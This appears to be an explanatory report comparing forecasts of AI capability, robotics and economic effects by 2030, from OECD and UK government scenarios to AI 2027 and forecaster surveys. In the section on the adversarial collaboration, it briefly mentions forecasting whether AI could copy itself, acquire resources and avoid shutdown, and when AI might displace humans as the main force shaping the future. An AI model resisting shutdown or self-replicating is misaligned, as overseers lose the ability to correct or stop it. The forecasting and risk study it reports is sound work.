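The main scenarios assume that physical skills will keep lagging behind software about as much as they do now. Two variants drop this assumption. In "Simple Robots", software progress slows, but new techniques let robots carry out multi-step tasks despite clutter, distractions and changes in lighting or weather, and both robot ratings rise to 3. In "Digital-Only AI", software keeps improving rapidly while both robot ratings stay at 2. Robots are more capable in the variant with less advanced software, so a general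 AI forecast isn't enough for a care home deciding whether to wait for robots.

Another variant describes AGI, which under the OECD's definition requires level 5 on all nine abilities, including the two for robots. The UK Government Office for Science defines AGI as human-level or better performance on most cognitive tasks, so the main "accelerates" scenario would count as AGI under the UK definition but not the OECD's.

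### How the OECD calculated the software figures

Hobbs and colleagues started with GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and METR's original doubling time of seven months. Eight doublings take 56 months, which is roughly the time from late 2025 to mid-2030:

137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes ≈ 24 days

These are 24-hour days, so the result is about 585 hours of human work, or 73 eight-hour days. Hobbs and colleagues describe such tasks as taking a person roughly a month, but someone working normal hours would need about three and a half months.

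In the "slows" scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so *n* doublings take

7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months

The horizon would double about 4.7 times in 56 months, reaching 58 hours. In the "stalls" scenario, it doubles only once, to about 4.6 hours, and then stops growing.

In the "accelerates" scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast. By mid-2030, about 15 doublings would bring the horizon to about 45 years of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues do not report that figure because they think the measure stops being useful beyond a month. They call the 10% reduction "relatively arbitrary". With a 30% reduction, this scenario would arrive in 2027, and with a 3% reduction, in 2034.

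The robotics and driving figures are harder to reproduce. Simulated robotics starts at 1.8 minutes and doubles every six months, which gives about 19 hours after 56 months, not the two days stated. Driving starts at 93 minutes and reaches about 11 hours, not the one day stated. The calculation may start from earlier dates for these two fields, which would allow more doublings.

### Whether progress can still stall

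The software figure for the "stalls" scenario was out of date almost as soon as the OECD published it. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and predicted a ceiling of 4.6 hours. By February 2026, METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours, which is the figure the Government Office for Science quotes.

Some of that difference comes from METR's switch to new tasks in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 137 minutes to 214. Doubling the new figure raises the OECD's ceiling to about seven hours. The margin of error around the 12-hour estimate includes seven hours, but METR then put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, which makes it very unlikely that progress stopped at the ceiling.

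The written description is also out of date. In the "stalls" scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and can do some university-level mathematics, but AI now solves research-level problems.

AI progress could still plateau later. Hobbs and colleagues allow for AI that improves rapidly until 2027 and then stops, for reasons such as a collapse in investment or a shortage of computing power. These could still occur, but AI would then stop at a much higher level than the scenario describes. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April and the best horizon has doubled every four months since, it is now about 64 hours. That is already above the OECD's mid-2030 figure for "slows", and at that rate it would reach the figure for "continues" in January 2028. Adjusting for METR's new tasks would make both dates two or three months later, though these figures are extrapolations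 too.

None of this rules out a stall in robotics. "Digital-Only AI" may now be a better description of a disappointing 2030 than "stalls".

### The UK's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its updated scenarios from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, whether it replaces workers, and how far countries cooperate. Each has a scale from 1 to 5. The first set of scenarios, from 2023, used five uncertainties, whose extremes could combine in 32 ways. The team removed the implausible combinations, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The updated set keeps much of that structure. The share of scenarios that involve slow progress, two of five, is not an estimate of its probability.

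| What AI can do by 2030 | Scenario | Adoption | Labour displacement | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Little extra growth |
| | Open Frontier | 3 | 3 | Some extra growth, with large layoffs in a few sectors |
| Match most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | 4 | 2 | A boom with stable unemployment |
| | Transformation Economy | 5 | 4 | Weaker growth and recession-level unemployment |
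| Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | 4 | 5 | Rapid growth with even higher unemployment |

AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but the economic results are very different. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most companies use AI to produce more with the staff they have. In Transformation Economy, companies automate many remote jobs, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Consumers then spend less, and much of the profit goes to American AI companies.

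The Transformation Economy scenario depends on institutions changing very quickly. In it, AI becomes able to do most remote work only in 2029, yet by 2030 it has displaced a large proportion of cognitive workers. Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect such reorganisation to take decades.

None of the five scenarios matches Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of very capable AI that spreads slowly. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption, but it sets adoption at 4 or 5 in all three of its high-capability scenarios. In Slow Burn, adoption moves at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century, but the AI is the least capable of the five. A department that tests a policy only against these scenarios will not find out how the policy performs if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

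The Government Office for Science expects much less of robots than of software. Annex A describes what they can do in 2030 at each level of AI progress:

- **Slower progress:** Robots do specific, repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories. The tasks need precision but little adaptability.
- **Continued progress:** Robots do some tasks in ordinary surroundings, where they deal with people and changing conditions, but they are not widespread outside industry.
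- **Rapid acceleration:** Robots handle complex tasks in changing surroundings, in many industries and roles.

The first description would mean almost no advance on 2026, when robots already fold laundry for a commercial cleaner and have tidied unfamiliar homes with mixed success. Even in the most advanced scenarios, large-scale automation of physical work comes after 2030. The Government Office for Science thinks it would become increasingly likely by 2040, and that questions of liability, safety and cost would hold it back until then.

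### What changed after 2023

The Government Office for Science published its 2023 scenarios only in April 2025 and has since rewritten them all. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because the team no longer thought AI would conclusively disappoint. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, because AI could hardly displace that many workers unless most companies used it. The team merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with more benefits. They also made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, so a scenario can have widespread use of AI without widespread job losses.

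Even the lowest capability score now means AI substantially better than that of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, by which time AI writes nearly all code and completes some tasks that would take an experienced person days. This resembles the OECD's "slows" scenario. None of the British scenarios is equivalent to the OECD's "stalls".

The supporting evidence is less up to date than the scenarios. In an annex, the Government Office for Science says the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In the introduction, it reports a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. The seven-month figure is an average over a longer period, and a department that used it to plan for 2030 would be assuming a sharp slowdown.

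### Whether the range is too wide to be useful

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives much the same range as the OECD. By 2030, AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This agreement is weak evidence that the range is right, because the publications share contributors. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio and had input from the writers of his report, and Hobbs contributed to the British scenarios as an outside expert.

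The scenarios range from a plateau to superhuman AI, so as forecasts they rule out very little. Hobbs and colleagues do not state how likely an outcome must be to count as "plausible", so the word could describe a future with a 2% chance or a 60% chance. They also say that their scenarios do not cover every plausible outcome, which means even a result outside the range would not prove them wrong.

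But considering several futures protects officials against relying on one wrong forecast, and it can reveal a policy that would fail badly in one of those futures. An official who planned around a single median forecast in 2025, for example, would have expected far slower progress in mathematics than occurred. Events can also contradict some of the scenarios' claims, as they did with the "stalls" ceiling.

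The argument for a wide range does not justify leaving out probabilities. In the retraining example, the pilot has the lowest average cost for any chance of large job losses between about 4% and 57%, so a planner could choose it with only a very rough estimate of that chance. LEAP's experts have already assigned probabilities to three broadly similar descriptions of 2030, so it can be done, though their probabilities may be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues also report that the experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", which is an informal forecast.

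The British scenarios have no probabilities attached, so planners have to decide which ones to study. When the UK's health department adapted them, it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health service should use it. That is a reasonable way to study the pressures of powerful AI, but it leaves out Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. The department would need that scenario to study what happens if hospitals buy AI that patients reject.

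## How the forecasts compare and why they differ

Most of the forecasters outside government give a date, but for different events and by different standards. "None stated" in the table means the forecaster gives nothing under that heading.

| Forecaster | Event | Success criterion | Stage | Date or probability | Condition | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | Any cognitive task an educated human can do | Capability | 2029 | None stated | Open |
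| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Leading AI company would sooner lose its software engineers than AI coding | Capability | Medians of about 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2030 (Lifland) | AI advances as fast as technically feasible | Open; pauses have partly broken the condition |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | None stated precisely | Capability | March 2028 | None stated | Open |
| Epoch AI | A minimum set of abilities | Benchmark scores | Capability | 2030; no overall probability | Companies keep adding computing power | Mathematics ahead of forecast |
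| LEAP experts | AGI | Beats very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Capability | 80% by 2100; median 2050 if so | The median assumes arrival before 2100 | Open; the panel's forecasts of test scores were too low |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Passes four tests, including building a model car | Capability | Median November 2030 | None stated | Open |
| Marcus | AI fails at least three of ten tasks | Ruling by an agreed panel | Capability | End of 2027; no probability | About $1 million of computing per task | Open |
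| Brooks | Robot that can get around almost any US home | Expensive product on sale | Deployment | No earlier than 2030 | None stated | Open; no laboratory demonstration |
| Brooks | Driverless taxis across the US | Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Deployment | No earlier than 2028 | None stated | Correct so far |
| Tesla | Mass production of Optimus | 20,000 robots a week | Production, before deployment | End of 2027 | None stated | Open; earlier targets missed |
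| Goldman Sachs | Humanoid shipments | 1.4 million a year | Deployment | 2035 | None stated | Too early to judge |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic transformation at the pace of electricity | None stated | Deployment and economic effect | Over decades; no probability | Less likely to hold if AI improves itself | Mostly consistent; AI revenue is the hardest evidence to explain |
| OECD | Four possible futures | Ratings on nine abilities | Capability | 2030; no probabilities | Each scenario has its own | "Stalls" overtaken in software |
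| UK government | Five possible futures | Scores on six uncertainties | All three | 2030; no probabilities | Each scenario has its own | Open |

The capability forecasts are mostly about software, and the deployment forecasts are mostly about machines. Kurzweil and Brooks do not contradict each other in any row of the table, though they seem to be at opposite ends of the debate.

### Four questions about the end of 2030

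A fairer comparison asks every forecaster the same questions:

1. Can AI complete month-long digital projects (about 160 hours of skilled human work) with little help?
2. Can a robot do ordinary housework, unaided, in a home it has never entered?
3. Do driverless taxis serve at least 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, if remote advice is allowed?
4. Is AI adding at least one percentage point a year to national growth?

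A dash means that the forecaster gives no usable answer. "Implied" marks an inference from a forecast about something else.

| Forecaster | Digital projects | Housework | Taxis | National output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes | – | – | – |
| AI Futures Project | Implied: probably | – | – | Radical change within a decade, but probably not by early 2029 |
| Epoch AI | In part: well-defined programming | – | – | Gains estimated, but undated |
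| LEAP experts | Implied: about one project in four | – | Implied: possible; 20% of ride-hailing trips | Implied: no |
| Metaculus | – | – | – | – |
| Marcus | Implied: no, as of 2029 | Implied: no, as of 2029 | – | – |
| Brooks | – | Implied: no | Possible from 2028 | Implied: no |
| Musk | Implied: yes | Implied: yes | – | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Possible in tests, unreliable in use | – | – | No |
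| OECD | In two of four scenarios | Below human level in all four | – | – |
| UK government | In three of five scenarios | Some chores at most, and not widely | – | A boom in two of five |

The "one in four" for LEAP comes from the panel's median forecast of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by about 2030. On the curve that fits GPT-5's results, this corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 45 hours and a 27% success rate on a 160-hour task. A company might find such a system useful if it could check the results cheaply, but it could not leave the system to run its projects unsupervised.

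The forecasts differ most on digital projects. Musk is almost the only forecaster who implies that robots will succeed at housework by 2030. In 2025, even Physical Intelligence called 15 years a realistic timeline.

Brooks's robotaxi forecast allows for service in 50 cities by the end of 2030, so an enthusiast who expects 50 cities in 2029 doesn't contradict it. If Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas are counted as 15 cities, the company would need to expand by about 35% a year to reach 50 by the end of 2030, and the number of areas it serves tripled in 2026.

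### Disagreements about definitions

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, breaks arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Definitions matter much more than moral premises to a forecast for 2030.

Suppose that in December 2029 a company sells a system that does almost any month-long computer project as well as a typical graduate. It does worse than good specialists in law and accounting, and it cannot control a robot.

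| Definition of AGI | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil: any cognitive task an educated human can do | Probably |
| UK government: human level or better on most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| LEAP: beats very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No, because of law and accounting |
| Metaculus: four tests, one of them for a robot | No, because it cannot build the car |
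| OECD: human level on nine abilities | No, because two of them concern robots |

The 21 years between Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and the LEAP panel's median of 2050 could come largely from different definitions. Kurzweil could count a system as fulfilling his forecast while the panel decided it fell short of theirs, even if they agreed about everything it could do. Wording alone can move dates by decades. AI Impacts got answers 69 years apart by asking about occupations instead of tasks. But nobody has asked both Kurzweil and the panel about the same system.

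Forecasters disagree even when they use the same measure. For METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, while the central trajectory of the *AI 2027* scenario reached 120 hours. Extending the recent trend from Claude Mythos Preview gives about 16 hours, a little over two doublings above the experts' figure and nearly three below the scenario's. The comparison favors the experts because their forecast was made eight months ahead, and the scenario's about twenty.

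### What the two camps agree on

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. Two months later they worked with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and others to list eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

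They define "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expect that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, and that industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually. They also agree that strong AGI in use within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

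Both camps thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. AI can do well on average and still make errors that no person would make. A travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure, but will not send the customer to London and then claim to have booked Paris.

They expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it does today, with people still doing most jobs. The *AI 2027* writers only barely agreed. Their median forecasts for strong AGI were then 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all later than their medians when they published the scenario in April.

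One forecast shared by both camps already looks too cautious. They expected that AI in early 2029 would not independently discover new science, but by September 2026 AI had solved six of the 50 open mathematics problems on Epoch AI's list, which arguably counts as such a discovery.

The last six points concern policy. For example, both camps want independent audits of AI companies and protection for whistleblowers, and both think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

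The remaining differences are mostly about what high test scores imply. *AI 2027* treats some research benchmarks as important evidence of how close automated AI research is. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure real jobs poorly, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* forecasts that errors like the flight-booking one will disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five.

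The camps agree about the next few years, so events in those years can do little to show which is right. For example, if both give a 50% chance that AI will still get flight bookings wrong in 2029, that outcome would not favor either camp.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement could take AI as far as *AI 2027* predicts. They regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and think building it would require experience in the real world, not just larger language models in a laboratory.

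Simple arithmetic shows why early data may not decide between the two camps. If AI does a fraction *f* of research work instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, research goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share of research work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 65% | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A reader of the Asterisk essay asked whether automating 60% to 70% of the work, with people still supplying the new ideas, would leave the world in "normal" territory. By this formula, research would go about three times as fast. The speedup would become explosive only when AI took over the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest. The formula ignores the time spent waiting for experiments to run, so it overstates how much AI would speed up research.

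If the speed-up in AI research kept growing with each new model, even after allowing for extra chips and staff, that would favour the AI Futures Project's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case if coding became almost fully automatic but research settled at two or three times its old speed.

### Does digital skill carry over to physical work?

In *AI 2027*, AI's skill at digital work carries over to physical work because superintelligent software designs the robots. Brooks and Goldberg doubt that smarter software can make up for the data that robots lack.

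Robot developers could test this by improving the language and vision parts of a robot's model while keeping its robot training data fixed. If the success rate in unfamiliar homes rose from its 2025 level of 50% to 80% to nearly 99%, digital skill would have carried over to physical tasks. If it rose only as developers added recordings of real contact, Brooks and Goldberg would be right about the cause. Their dates could still be wrong, because rich AI companies might buy the recordings.

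The evidence so far suggests that progress in AI models carries over only partly to robots. Robots controlled by models first trained on internet text and pictures can follow instructions in unfamiliar kitchens, but they are still far less reliable there than families would need.

### How fast do organisations adopt?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The two camps disagree partly about which AI people will be adopting, because strong AGI, as both define it, would be at least as adaptable as the staff it joined.

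Evidence about how fast companies adopt today's tools therefore cannot settle how fast they would adopt strong AGI. It is still relevant to forecasts for 2030, because most of the forecasters expect at least some of today's limits to last until about then.

A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would have changed his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant had worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's tests suggest that none did, although they covered office work rather than personal errands. Evidence of faster adoption would be companies letting AI agents act unchecked where mistakes are expensive, followed by higher output per worker. Slower adoption would look more likely if AI keeps passing harder tests while people still check nearly everything it does.

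### An organised argument between worried and unworried forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises an attempt, in April and May 2023, to find out whether forecasters disagree because they have never listened to one another properly. The project focused on the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, but many of the questions concerned AI in 2030.

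Eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding video calls in pairs. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They and the organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that could change someone's mind, most of which could be checked by 2030.

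Hardly anyone was persuaded. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments had begun to take AI seriously, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the groups' median probabilities for events by 2030:

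| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI robotics | 20% | 5% |
| AI writes AI | 10% | 2% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% |

The sceptics expected slightly more from AI in coding and mathematics, but much less in robotics, AI building AI and economic growth. This pattern closely matches the three disputes about the world. The match is only suggestive, because most of these were ten-minute forecasts by 22 people whom the institute had chosen for disagreeing about risk.

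The condition in the growth question is also harder to meet than it looks, because if growth averages 2.5% for the first three of the seven years, it must average about 5.1% for the other four. The answer would not change either group's median forecast of risk. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and risk, and some noted that the United States had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s.

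One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Shifts are small partly because a low forecast limits how much a person can consistently expect to raise it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

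The groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI would come than about what would follow. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the dispute to differences in how the two groups reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary objected that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to argue from theory. That is fair, but it does not make long arguments more reliable. Members of each group said they would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds.

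The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Participants estimated the risk if AI had caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% when the organisers asked them to think for about an hour. A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, was published in 2025. Most of the study's questions will not be resolved until 2030.

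### Overconfidence on every side

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) has about 30 questions for readers on AI in 2027 and 2030, from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. Readers answer half of them with the probability of an event, and the rest with a range they are 90% sure contains the correct value.

A few months later he could already tell that many of the ranges were too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, gives the example of a question about what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Whatever the result, at most half of the readers can be right. Four invented ranges show how that is possible before anyone knows the answer:

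| Reader | 90% range |
|---|---|
| A | 40–60% |
| B | 55–75% |
| C | 80–95% |
| D | 90–99% |

No number falls inside more than two of the four ranges, so at least two readers' ranges must miss the answer. If people's 90% ranges were reliable, about nine in ten would contain the answer over many questions. Anyone unsure could have answered 0–100%. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among those who thought language models would never be useful.

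His readers chose to take part and are not the forecasters in the table, but the result is still a reason to distrust single dates such as Kurzweil's 2029. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder, from mid-2027 to 2085, probably reflects the uncertainty better.

Past errors also justify wide ranges, because forecasts have been both too high and too low. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores in 2025 and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters expected scores close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score was only about 80%. Its author estimated that 5–10% of the test's problems were faulty and doubted that this explained the gap. OpenAI's audit later found faults in about one in six problems, so faulty problems may explain part of the gap.
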